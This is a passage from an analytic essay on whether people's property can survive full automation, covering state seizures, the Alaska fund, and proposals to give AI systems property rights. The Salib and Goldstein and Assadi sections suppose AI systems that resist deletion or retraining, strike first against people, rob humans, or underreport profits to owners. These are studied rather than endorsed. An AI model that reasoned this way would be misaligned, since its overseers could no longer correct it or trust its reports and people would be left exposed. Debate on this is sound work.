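The clearest American test of whether judges can stop a seizure came during the Korean War. In April 1952 the steelworkers' union was about to strike, and President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The union put off the strike, and for most of the next eight weeks the same managers and workers went on making steel under nominal government control. Borretti expects AI to keep working after a seizure, as these people did for a short time.

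The companies sued. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the president could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. Truman gave them back at once. The strike then went ahead and lasted 53 days, so by obeying the court, a government at war lost a great deal of steel.

This is the best evidence in this section that law can restrain a state, because a court with no soldiers overruled the commander of the armed forces. But the ruling was about who may order a seizure. Congress could have authorised one, though the constitution would then have required the government to pay the owners fairly. Truman also had political reasons to comply, since many newspapers and members of Congress opposed the seizure, and Congress could have impeached him.

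Korea was not a fight for the country's survival either. In 1944, during a much larger war, the same court had upheld, also by six to three, an order that excluded Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The government removed about 120,000 people, most of them citizens, and many lost their homes, farms and shops. Unlike these families, the steel companies were rich, well connected and important to the Korean War effort. On Borretti's premise, future shareholders might be more like the families than the steel companies.

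In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

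The government coerced Anthropic without expropriating its owners. It took no shares, computers or software, and the owners kept the right to sell the company or collect its profits. They risked losing business and some of their freedom to decide how customers could use the product. Anthropic's record share sale came less than two months after the appeals ruling, so investors do not seem to have been deterred.

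The appeals court's reasoning matters more for the future than the penalty. According to the law firm, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If armies and ministries come to depend on AI, governments could use the same argument against any company that can change what its AI does. They could then demand control of the models without taking the shares. Shareholders would still have a claim on the profits but much less say over the models.

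### Investors and rival states

Owners have some protection as long as the state needs them to build things. Suppose the state in the earlier example seizes assets that yield 10, loses a tenth of the output, and nobody invests afterwards. Its income stays at 9. If it had left the owners alone in an economy growing 3 per cent a year, its tax revenue would have taken about 37 years to rise from 3 to 9, longer than most rulers are in office. At 30 per cent growth, it would have taken just over four years. Fast growth would therefore make confiscation a costlier mistake, provided that the growth depended on private investors.

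If the AI systems that choose and build new data centres for private owners worked just as well for a ministry, growth would continue after a seizure and the state would lose nothing by waiting. There would still be an argument for many owners. If a single ministry backs the wrong technology, the whole economy suffers, whereas competing investors make different mistakes and lose their own money. A far-sighted government could value private ownership for this reason, or it could try to get the same benefit by setting up competing state funds.

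Foreign governments can offer owners refuge but can seldom make a state return what it has taken. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the former majority shareholders of Yukos about $50 billion. Russia has fought the award ever since and has not paid. Rivalry between states can also make seizure more likely. In Borretti's story, a threat from another country gives the government its reason to seize property.

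Owners and their neighbours might resist by force, as the peasants of Tambov did. Assadi told AXRP that weak groups often do serious damage to a stronger opponent, even when they lose. Filan added that an opponent with more valuable property has more to lose to sabotage, though AI systems might also be much better at guarding it. Shareholders are worse placed to resist than peasants, who can hide grain from soldiers, because a database entry recording ownership can be changed without going near the owner.

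### When inequality stops buying growth

Borretti says the crux of the disagreement is how much political power the rich have, and thinks they have less than people suppose. In *Inequality &lt;&gt; Democracy &lt;&gt; ASI*, an essay published on LessWrong in November, frmsaul (2026) expects seizure to come from voters rather than generals. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) frmsaul argues that most voters in liberal democracies dislike inequality but accept low taxes on capital gains and inheritance because they believe these policies produce growth. American elites make the policies easier to accept by giving ordinary people a share of the gains, through workplace pensions, mortgage subsidies and policies that keep house prices rising. Once AI does all the work and decides where capital goes, inequality no longer brings growth, and voters will turn against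 it. frmsaul concludes that a country can then keep any two of inequality, democracy and superintelligence, but not all three.

This develops Alexander's suggestion that voters may lose patience with plutocrats who no longer do anything useful. But it leaves out that inequality could still raise growth because the rich save more. The economy in the earlier example invests half its output and grows 30 per cent a year. If voters move a tenth of all output from investment to their own spending, and growth falls in proportion, the economy will grow 24 per cent a year and be 38 per cent smaller after ten years than it would have been. Voters might happily make that trade, but they could avoid most of the loss by changing who owns the capital and leaving the investment in place.

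The past few decades are more reassuring for the rich. Most of the new inequality in the United States has benefited the top 1 per cent, and even the top 0.01 per cent, groups so small that the rest of the electorate could easily outvote them. *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?* considers five possible explanations. One is that Republicans and many Democrats came to accept a form of free-market capitalism with lower top tax rates and less support for government transfers. That acceptance fits frmsaul's bargain and might not survive the end of it. Another is that immigration and low turnout among the poor have weighted the electorate towards people with higher incomes. Full automation would not correct that unless losing their wages led more people to vote.

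Great fortunes might also change the democracy meant to restrain them. Bell and Korinek (2024) warn in *AI's economic peril to democracy* that AI-driven inequality threatens democracy through both elite influence and popular discontent. But Ansell and Samuels (2018), in *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, found no support in past data for the common belief that inequality lowers the quality of democracy. They explain that democracy can serve the economic interests of elites, who often help design its institutions. An owner who fears Borretti's generals has good reason to want an elected parliament and independent courts, even if they bring higher taxes.

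That reasoning holds only while the rich are more afraid of the state than of the voters. Owners who controlled automated police and soldiers might decide they no longer had to accept elections or taxes.

Unlike a billionaire, a person living off a small holding would lose little from a heavy tax on the largest fortunes, and she would gain if the government shared out the proceeds. She has more to fear from a state that no longer needs her vote, whether generals or the largest shareholders run it.

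## Proposals to give AI systems property rights

Several writers propose letting AI systems own property, so that the systems running the factories and the police would have their own reasons to respect a small shareholder's shares. An AI system with savings would lose something if property law broke down, so it might uphold that law even when it could profit from robbing people. This argument doesn't require AI systems to care about anyone, and it is the strongest case that human property could survive among far more capable owners.

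### Law before values

The economist Robin Hanson set out the basic idea in 2009 in *Prefer law to values*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. When he asked a class of undergraduates what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop were happier with powerful robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed what matters most.

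Hanson compares the question to choosing a country to live in. An emigrant would want cheap goods, buyers for her skills and little risk of theft or violence. She wouldn't look for a nation of short, sickly people, or study how its citizens answer surveys about their values. Someone choosing a place to retire cares less about selling skills, but still needs neighbours who leave her property alone. Hanson expects people among vastly more capable robots to be in the retiree's position. He argues that they would be safe if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as among themselves, whereas a law that protected only people would have no other defenders.

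One reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, objects that shared values could be worth far more than trade, because being able to buy things from the world economy is good, but a world economy devoted to pleasing you would be much better. A reader of Hanson's post added that engineers who could make a robot obey the law could presumably give it other good values. Both points are fair, and given them, Hanson's proposal seems most useful as insurance in case engineers fail to give AI systems good values.

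But a robot with the wrong values would need some reason to obey the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the worry that a powerful AI would take a person's property whenever its value to the AI, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded anything the person could produce with it. If a farm yields 10 in human hands and 100 in an AI system's, and stealing it costs 20, then by this reasoning the AI system should steal it. Two later proposals give different reasons why stealing might be a mistake for the AI system.

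### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to ask when people and AI systems would fight. Their model covers AI systems that have goals conflicting with people's, can plan strategically, and might win or lose a fight with people. It applies whether or not the systems are conscious.

Under present law an AI system is its maker's property, and the maker can copy, retrain or delete it. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The first system can't pursue its own goals once it is gone, so it has a reason to resist, and the police would take the company's side. Each party also has a reason to make any attack decisive, because a half-beaten opponent could strike back. Salib and Goldstein give the outcomes these values:

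| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, attacking too brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have received 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that relations between people and AI might resemble an easier game, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

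Threatening the AI system with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects deletion. People could instead promise not to delete it needlessly, while still making it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI system that obeys under this promise gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. Obeying is better for it than fighting, so there is peace. But if people grew kinder and left the system alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them.

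The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack is more destructive, leaving 3,999 to share instead of 5,000. The AI system must get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and people must get more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Together these amounts exceed 3,999, so no promise can satisfy both sides.

Even where the calculation favors peace, the AI system may not believe that people will keep their promise. Every concession requires people to give something up, so they have a reason to withdraw it later. If they expect AI to become stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they can still win. A contract not to fight would not solve the problem, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts that would enforce it.

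### What repeated trade adds

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, all of which companies already have. They begin with an ordinary sale in which the buyer values some goods at 6 and the seller values them at 1, so both would gain from trading at a price of 3. Without a court, the buyer would do best to take the goods and not pay, and the seller to take the money and not deliver. Each can foresee this, so they don't trade. If a court makes defaulters pay, neither side gains by breaking the deal.

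Under such a contract, an AI system could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Today the customer could take the vaccine and refuse to pay, and even if the customer paid, the system's owner could confiscate the computing time. The right to own property would let the system keep what it earned.

These bargains are small enough for a court to enforce, and each one creates new wealth, which a war would cut off. Suppose trade is worth 100 a year to each side and both discount the future at 4 per cent a year. All future trade is then worth 2,500 today. This raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 5,500, which is more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

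Trade makes peace possible here but does not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by waiting. With these numbers, staying peaceful is the better choice only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If trade were worth 1,000 a year, a 5 per cent chance would be enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains from trade to become "astronomical", and if they are right, even deeply suspicious parties should prefer trade.

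Rights would also make it possible to deter AI systems with punishment. A fine can't deter a system that owns nothing and expects to be deleted, but it can deter one that has savings and plans to use them. Salib and Goldstein do not claim that this would prevent every conflict, and their argument excludes AI systems so powerful that they would need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

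### What people would have to sell

The gains from trade last only while people have something that AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein point out that people own all the computers at present, but this doesn't give AI systems much reason to keep the peace, because a system strong enough to seize a data centre could stop paying rent for it. Human work protects people better, because an AI system that killed people would lose their work, although it might try to force them to work instead.

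Salib and Goldstein argue that people may remain better than AI at some valuable activities for a long time. Once AI is better at all of these, they expect, based on comparative advantage, that AI systems will leave less valuable tasks to people because the systems' time will be too valuable to spend on them.

In the earlier example of the contracts and phone calls, comparative advantage gave a person work, but at only five cents an hour. If eight billion people each worked 2,000 hours a year at that rate, their work would be worth $800 billion. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, that is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of output. An AI system that could put people's land and energy to better use would therefore lose very little by going without their labour.

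Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest while AI still depends on human workers. It weakens as the economy approaches full automation, when people would depend most on their property.

### A rule that protects the obsolete

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* assumes that people may be unable to sell their labor. He would give rights to AI systems with lasting goals of their own, which he doesn't think current chatbots have. These systems could refuse work, earn wages and own shares, land or bonds. People could still own everything except the AI systems.

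Assadi regards secure property as a convention that owners follow because they expect others to and because switching to another rule would be disruptive. He doesn't think it rests on human instinct. Hunter-gatherers mostly had to share what they killed, and a skilled hunter who refused might face ridicule, exile or even murder. If people learned to respect property because it was useful, AI systems could respect it for the same reason.

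As with war communism, he argues that taking one group's property frightens the rest. On the AXRP podcast, he imagined three generations of AI, A, B and C, with A the least capable and C the most. People are less capable than all three and no longer produce anything. If the others take people's property, A will see that it could be next.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why A should worry, since it still does useful work and the AI systems could agree to rob only those who do none. Assadi replied that better systems will eventually take over A's work, and it will then have to live on its savings, as people do. A rule that allows taking property from those who do no useful work is bad for anyone who expects to stop working. B is in the same position once C can replace it, and so is C if a further generation is on the way.

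The strength of this reason depends on the sums involved. Suppose B has savings of 100 and could gain 10 by robbing people, but the robbery would raise the chance of C later robbing an obsolete B by 20 percentage points. If B is certain to become obsolete, its expected loss is 20, so it should leave people alone. If B thinks it has only a 40 per cent chance of becoming obsolete, its expected loss is 8, which is less than the 10 it would gain from the robbery.

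The fear of setting a precedent therefore protects people best when AI systems own a lot and people own little. It protects them least at the beginning, when people own nearly everything and AI systems have few savings to lose, but AI systems would also be weakest then and would still need human help. People are in danger whenever AI systems are strong enough to rob them but own too little to fear the consequences. Letting AI systems build up property early would shorten that period.

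A second weakness appears if C knows that nothing will ever replace it. C then has no reason to fear setting a precedent, so it can rob B. If B foresees this, it gains nothing by sparing people, and A can follow the same reasoning. The protection therefore fails for every generation, unless none can be sure it is the last. Filan suggested on AXRP that engineers would presumably reach the most efficient possible AI eventually. Assadi thinks this is far off, and that fashions would keep changing even then. The best system for making one year's popular toy might be no use for making the next year's.

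### Systems that never become obsolete

An AI system could also avoid obsolescence by upgrading itself. On AXRP, Assadi answered that people might be able to upgrade themselves too, perhaps after copying their minds into computers. Filan doubted that they could keep up, because engineers can design AI systems to be easy to improve, but nobody designed the human brain that way, and a digital copy would have the same awkward structure. Assadi pointed out that upgraded people would only need to stay useful, not match the best AI. He also mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that anyone altered that much would no longer be human. Filan seems right about the difficulty, and shareholders might not want their safety to depend on altering their own minds.

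Assadi has a better answer, which allows that some systems may never become obsolete. Suppose these systems do 60 per cent of the work, and weaker systems that could become obsolete do the other 40 per cent. If the stronger systems robbed people, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher pay. In an economy with an output of 1,000, the weaker systems would produce 400, so a fall of one-tenth in their production would reduce output by 40. The robbery would then have to bring in more than 40 to be worthwhile, and it might not if people owned little.

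Filan replied that the stronger systems could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Human conquerors can't do that, so conquest might tempt AI systems more than humans. Assadi answered that computers are much easier to destroy than land, and that the weaker systems might wreck their own data centre before anyone could take it. Small, cheap models may also remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the victors would have to rebuild them.

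The threat of a strike gives weaker AI systems little protection if stronger systems can replace them, just as it gives little to human workers facing automation. If the economy always needs many kinds of AI, the threat could remain effective for a long time.

### Ants, pigs and the ice cream seller

AI systems might also protect one another's property and leave people out, if they were far better than people at making and keeping agreements. Assadi doubts that they would ever coordinate perfectly. Even rational parties fail to agree when each has secrets it can't safely reveal, or when neither can guarantee its own future behaviour. AI systems might show each other their code, but a neural network is hard to understand even from the inside. They might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one of them could hide a back door in it. As long as they have to judge each other partly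 by past behaviour, an AI system that robbed people would damage its reputation with the others.

However, AI systems might not need to coordinate perfectly to take people's property while respecting each other's. People are quite bad at coordinating, yet they respect one another's property while taking what they like from animals. Assadi replies with an argument from the researcher Katja Grace, who argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't explain an offer to them. Ants would be very useful for cleaning the insides of pipes, for example, and Assadi told AXRP that he would gladly pay mosquitoes in fake blood to stay away. AI systems can talk to people, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

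Filan suspected that people might still look like ants to a sufficiently advanced AI. A dog can learn a few words but can't grasp what a company is, and people may be similarly unable to grasp some forms of cooperation. For instance, AI systems might accurately simulate a business partner to see whether it would cheat them. Assadi answered that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand how Amazon works, and Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. In Assadi's view, those who start in the same property system keep whatever rights they can understand, even if others later invent more complicated ones.

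But Amazon doesn't run the courts or the police. The ice cream seller is safe from Amazon largely because a government that neither of them owns would punish the theft, and because he can vote for that government. If Amazon employed every judge and police officer, its restraint would be better evidence. The Osage also shared a property system with their guardians, yet the local court helped the guardians rob them.

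Filan also gave the example of pigs, which can't understand property but do in some sense understand that they don't want to die. By Assadi's logic, people who expect to live among more capable AI have a reason not to set a precedent for killing weaker creatures, but they still eat pork. Assadi replied that pigs don't observe any rule against killing, and that most people have never considered how AI might one day judge them, whereas AI systems would know from the start that more capable ones were coming.

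Filan pointed out that people who work on AI risk have considered it, and most of them still aren't vegetarians. Neither man had figures. The comparison is also imperfect, because killing a pig breaks no existing agreement, while robbing people would break one that the AI systems themselves relied on. But it is about the closest thing to a real test of whether fear of a more capable successor makes anyone treat the weak better, and the result is discouraging.

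### If one system gets far ahead

None of this would restrain a single AI system that outgrew the rest of the world in a few days, because there would be no other owners for it to alarm. Assadi fears a sudden encounter between a powerful society of AI systems and a human one, like the one in Tasmania. He therefore has to argue that AI will spread gradually through the existing economy.

In the essay, last edited in January 2026, Assadi uses a number called *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put into it so far. If *r* is above 1, AI systems that improve their own software could set off an explosion of progress. If it is below 1, the improvements gradually die out. Assadi thought there was about an even chance that *r* had been above 1 in recent years. But those years also brought many more chips and much more data,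 and a sudden explosion would happen without such increases. He put the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

He gave AXRP a similar figure, again 5 to 10 per cent, for the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement if AI systems had property rights. He thought the risk might be twice as high without them. Both figures are his own guesses. He expected most of the risk that remained under his proposal to come from a single system, or a closely coordinated group, getting far ahead of everyone else.

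### Why anyone would build an AI they can't own

If an AI system could keep its wages, a company might have little reason to spend billions training it. Filan has suggested that a proposal for such rights could be a disguised proposal to pause AI development. Assadi partly agrees. He said on AXRP that a company could still profit if it knew how to make an AI system that chose to hand over its wages. The proposal would therefore stop only companies that couldn't align their systems, which are the ones Assadi would most like to stop. A milder version would give the company a fixed share of the system's earnings.

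At present, a company that builds a dangerous AI system keeps the profits while everyone shares the risk. Assadi compares this to American slavery. When Virginia legislators debated abolition after Nat Turner's rebellion, someone likened slaveholding to running a tiger farm, which may pay the farmer well but endangers the neighbours. Assadi also worries that AI systems without rights would have a natural reason to unite against people. Slave revolts in ancient Rome and in Haiti led to massacres of free people, including people who had owned no slaves.

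Filan objected to relying on generous AI systems. If a company can train a system to give away its wages, it can presumably train it not to rob people, who then don't need AI property rights to protect them. Assadi replied that values may drift as AI systems build their successors. The tenth generation might be disloyal even if the first ones were loyal, and he would want property law to be firmly in place by then. Property law makes sense as a backup, provided the loyal generations maintain it.

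### Keeping the title and losing the share

People could give up most of the world's wealth in return for this protection. Assadi expects AI systems to end up controlling most property whatever people do, because they will be better workers, earn more and invest what they earn. Giving them rights would probably speed this up.

If a company owns an AI system that produces 100 a year and costs 20 to run, the company's shareholders get the other 80. If the system instead owns itself and owes the company a tenth of its wages for having made it, the shareholders get 10. The system has 70 left to invest each year, and people's share of total wealth shrinks much as the British landowners' did. If competition from copies pushed the system's pay down to its running costs, most of the gain would go to its customers instead, through lower prices.

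Hanson is content for people to have a small share. He writes that in such a rich universe, their "retirement income" should buy them "a comfortable if not central place" from which to watch. He may well be right about most goods, though not necessarily about land.

Hanson is less reassuring about power. He notes that a country admitting many immigrants might worry that they would vote to overturn its laws. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems no political rights, which they think are probably unnecessary for keeping the peace. People would then have all the votes while AI systems held most of the wealth. Britain's industrial towns were in a milder version of the AI systems' position before 1832, when Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own. The towns' growing wealth helped them win representation. AI systems that owned property might also press for representation, or pay for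 the campaigns of politicians who suited them.

### Companies run by AI and owned by people

A newer proposal would let AI systems use property without ultimately owning it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and people would own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The main purpose of the A-corp proposal is to show who is responsible when something goes wrong. A single job may involve dozens of copies of several companies' models, and many of those copies stop existing when they finish. Under the proposal, every action would need a digital signature that traced it to one A-corp, and a public register would name that A-corp's human owners. The A-corp's AI manager would hold a master key and could issue limited permissions, so that one copy might read a network's settings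 while another could spend up to $100. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested.

Arbel and colleagues expect this to give AI managers good reasons to behave well. A manager needs the company's money and computing power to achieve anything, so it would avoid fines and keep its keys away from systems with other goals. A-corps whose managers did this badly would run out of money.

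American law already allows part of the arrangement. An AI system can't own anything, but a company can, and its human directors can generally leave much of the work to AI. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, so they can't hand over the board there. Wyoming and Tennessee have gone further by recognising organisations whose members govern them through software, usually on a blockchain. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software could already control a company through private agreements. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, but those laws wouldn't obviously prevent an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company.

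Humans would own all of an A-corp's wealth, at least legally. But a firmer human claim on the company weakens the case for peace, because it leaves the AI system with less to lose by rebelling. The AI manager has no secure stake, since the owner could pay out everything as dividends and close the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a sensible owner might reward a successful manager by letting it spend some of the assets on its own goals. Since the owner could stop at any time, that reward looks much like the mere promises that fail in Salib and Goldstein's game.

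The owner's claim may also be hard to enforce in practice. An AI manager that understood the business far better than she did and wanted more of the profits for its own goals could underreport them.

Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that A-corps would create an AI oligarchy by asking, "Compared to what?" Without A-corps, they argue, the gains from automation might go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, or limit their size, and people would still have the vote. This answer depends on elections continuing to decide what governments do and on voters choosing to share the gains, because the A-corps' profits would otherwise go only to people with enough capital to own one.

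## The Alaska fund and plans to spread ownership of AI

People with too little capital to own an AI-run company could still live on its profits if a government collected and distributed a share of them. Alaska has done this with oil money since 1982. Almost every resident, including children, gets an equal payment each year without having to work or prove need.

### How one signature halved the dividend

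In 1976, the year before the Prudhoe Bay oil pipeline opened, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. The state can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. A law from the early 1980s assigns about half of the fund's average earnings over five years to a dividend for residents.

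The first dividend was $1,000. Dividends have since ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, which included a one-off payment for energy costs. Someone who collected every dividend from 1982 to 2025 received about $54,000, or a little over $1,200 a year, which is a real help to a large family but not enough to live on.

After oil prices fell in 2014, Alaska, which has no income tax or statewide sales tax, ran deficits of billions of dollars. In 2016 the legislature still approved a full dividend of around $2,050 a person. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, and each resident received $1,022.

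A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former senators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment allowed a standing law to send the fund's earnings to residents automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State* in 2017. Alaska's constitution generally forbids lawmakers to reserve revenue in advance for particular purposes. The court held that the amendment exempted only the royalties going into the fund, not the earnings paid out. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend each year, and the governor can veto it.

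Legislatures kept paying less than the formula amount even though the dividend was popular. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent of voters had opposed using the fund's earnings for government, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends. Under a law passed in 2018, the state draws about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year. In 2025 the draw was roughly $5,000 per resident, and the dividend was $1,000. Most of the rest paid for public services, so Alaskans still got some benefit from it, but cutting an equal payment takes as much money from a poor family as from a rich one.

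### A payment and a title

If each Alaskan had owned a share of the fund outright, Walker could have raised the same sum by taxing it, but he would have needed both chambers to pass a bill. Because the dividend was only a payment, he could cut it alone, and overriding him would have taken three-quarters of all legislators. People who receive a payment have to gather a majority every year to keep it, whereas owners keep their income unless a majority votes to take it.

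Alaska also has an example of titles. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native land claims by transferring 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations owned by Alaska Natives. Shareholders could not sell their shares for 20 years, and Congress later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. The ban avoided the rapid sales that followed allotment under the Dawes Act. No governor can veto the corporations' dividends. But some of the corporations lost a lot of money, and people born after 1971 received no shares automatically.

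A title isn't always safer, however. The Osage had titles to their oil income, and guardians stole it, while the Alaskan payment has arrived every year for more than four decades. Alaskans could vote, while the Osage could not outvote their neighbours. Alaska collects little tax from its residents' work, so the dividend's survival is mildly encouraging for people who expect to have no work to tax. But the state still needs its residents to run its schools and offices.

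### From charity to an off switch

Trammell and Ho sort proposals for sharing AI's gains by how much control over the capital people would get, leaving aside how a state would raise the money. Charity gives recipients no control. In theory, robot owners could keep donating because the others would stop cooperating with anyone who didn't. But a shock or a new bargain among the rich could end this arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

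Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. People with no capital would have something to live on, and a payment set as a percentage of national output would grow with the economy. They would control the capital only through their votes for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies operating in the country. Trammell and Ho suggest that the state might also limit borrowing against future payments, as American law does for social security, so that nobody could give up a lifetime's income for short-term spending.

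A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one for the United States in June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). The government can vote the fund's shares and receives dividends even from a company that moves abroad, so it has more control than it would by taxing companies. But citizens depend on the government to pass the money on, as Alaskans do.

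Universal basic capital gives each citizen income-producing assets, such as shares in an index fund. The citizen receives the dividends and votes directly, even if the company moves. Millions of small owners would also have a reason to defend shareholders' rights. But citizens could in some respects have less control than through a public fund, because ten million people with a few shares each will struggle to confront a company's managers the way a fund with a 10 per cent stake can.

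The most extreme proposal gives each citizen machines with a "kill switch" that lets the owner redirect, shut down or even destroy them. Trammell and Ho admit that the switch may sound cartoonish and could be dangerous, but it would let people withdraw their capital as strikers withdraw their labour. A government could no longer ignore them without losing production.

| Proposal | What it would repair | What it would leave open |
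|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Immediate need, while donors keep giving | Everything else |
| Basic income | Too little to live on; keeping pace, if payments rise with output | Control of assets; the state's reason to keep paying |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Too little ownership, collectively; keeping pace through varied investments | Citizens' hold over the state |
| Universal basic capital | Too little ownership, individually; some control through votes | Poor information and bad advice; the state's reason to enforce |
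| Capital with off switches | Practical control; a cost to any state that stops enforcing | Whether owners can keep the switches working |

None of the five gives AI systems a reason to accept human ownership, and off switches could make matters worse. In Salib and Goldstein's game, fear of deletion gives an AI system its motive to attack first. New machines would also need switches. If the stock of machines grew 30 per cent a year and only today's machines had switches, those machines would make up about 7 per cent of the stock after ten years, even if none wore out.

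A government could instead hand out cash and let people buy whatever assets they liked. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might not. First, people who are used to living on wages might save too little or invest badly. Second, concentrated ownership could harm everyone, for example if the richest could use fleets of autonomous drones to gain political power. Third, a large fund can invest in private firms that are closed to small savers, or fit off switches more cheaply than each owner could. The second reason is the strongest one for restricting people's choices, because a person who sells her shares to a billionaire may weaken her neighbours' position as well as her own.

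### Two schemes from October 2026

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund on 18 October that would start with 5 per cent of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval. For every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline, the board could add another 2 per cent. The fund might make large donations to charities or give money directly to "specific populations", possibly including workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

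However generous it became, the fund would be philanthropy, because the public would have no claim on it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic would wholly own the company holding the shares and, three days after the announcement, had not said who would oversee the fund or benefit from it. The board would decide on the extra shares, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of its members, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

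Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November (Bhuiyan 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). Five per cent of that is $65 billion. The sums below are in today's dollars. They assume that this value is the baseline, that each further step requires a value 50 per cent above the last, that the board grants every increase, and that the fund sells everything at the full price and divides the proceeds equally.

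| Anthropic's value | Fund's stake | One payment to each of 340 million Americans | One payment to each of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 trillion | 5% | $191 | $8 |
| $13 trillion | 15% | $5,700 | $240 |
| $1,300 trillion | 39% | $1.5 million | $63,000 |

At a 4 per cent return, $1.5 million yields $60,000 a year and $63,000 yields about $2,500. So even after thousandfold growth, the fund could either support Americans in comfort or give everyone in the world a modest supplement. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic estimates earlier pledges and the fund would together commit about 20 per cent of its shares to public benefit. Those shares would be worth about $760 per American at the November price, though the earlier pledges needn't go to individuals.

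Elon Musk's gift would give American children legal ownership of shares. On 19 October he promised every "kid" in America one of his SpaceX shares, a gift worth nearly $11 billion in total (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*). In November SpaceX (2026) added to the plan one new share for every currently active Trump Account, a tax-advantaged investment account for American children, and said Musk would match it. The company warned that the plan could still need approval from governments or others.

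The government automatically opened most of the nearly 70 million such accounts. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, values two shares per child at about $255, or nearly $18 billion in total. SpaceX hasn't said whether accounts parents haven't claimed yet will qualify. Families generally can't sell donated shares for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first.

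At a 4 per cent return, $255 yields about $10 a year. If the shares rose a thousandfold in real terms, the same gift would yield about $10,000 a year. The children would own about 1 per cent of SpaceX and have about 0.2 per cent of the votes, while Musk controls about 82 per cent of them.

Musk has since promised every child another share each year. If the number of children stayed the same, his present holding of about 45 per cent of the company would last nearly 90 years. A child who received a share every year from birth to 17 would have 18 shares, worth about $2,300 at the November price. Musk can stop giving at any time, but he can't take back shares a child already owns. Adults without capital get nothing from the scheme.

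Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a forerunner of both schemes, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became a substantial fraction of the world's output. Companies might agree while such profits seemed remote, because signing would cost them little. Suppose the clause took 20 per cent of profits above 1 per cent of world output. With output at $100 trillion, a company that made $5 trillion in profit would pay $800 billion, or $100 for each person on Earth. Unlike Anthropic's fund, the clause would bind the company in advance, but a court would still have to enforce it against what might be the most powerful company in history.

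### Finding the money

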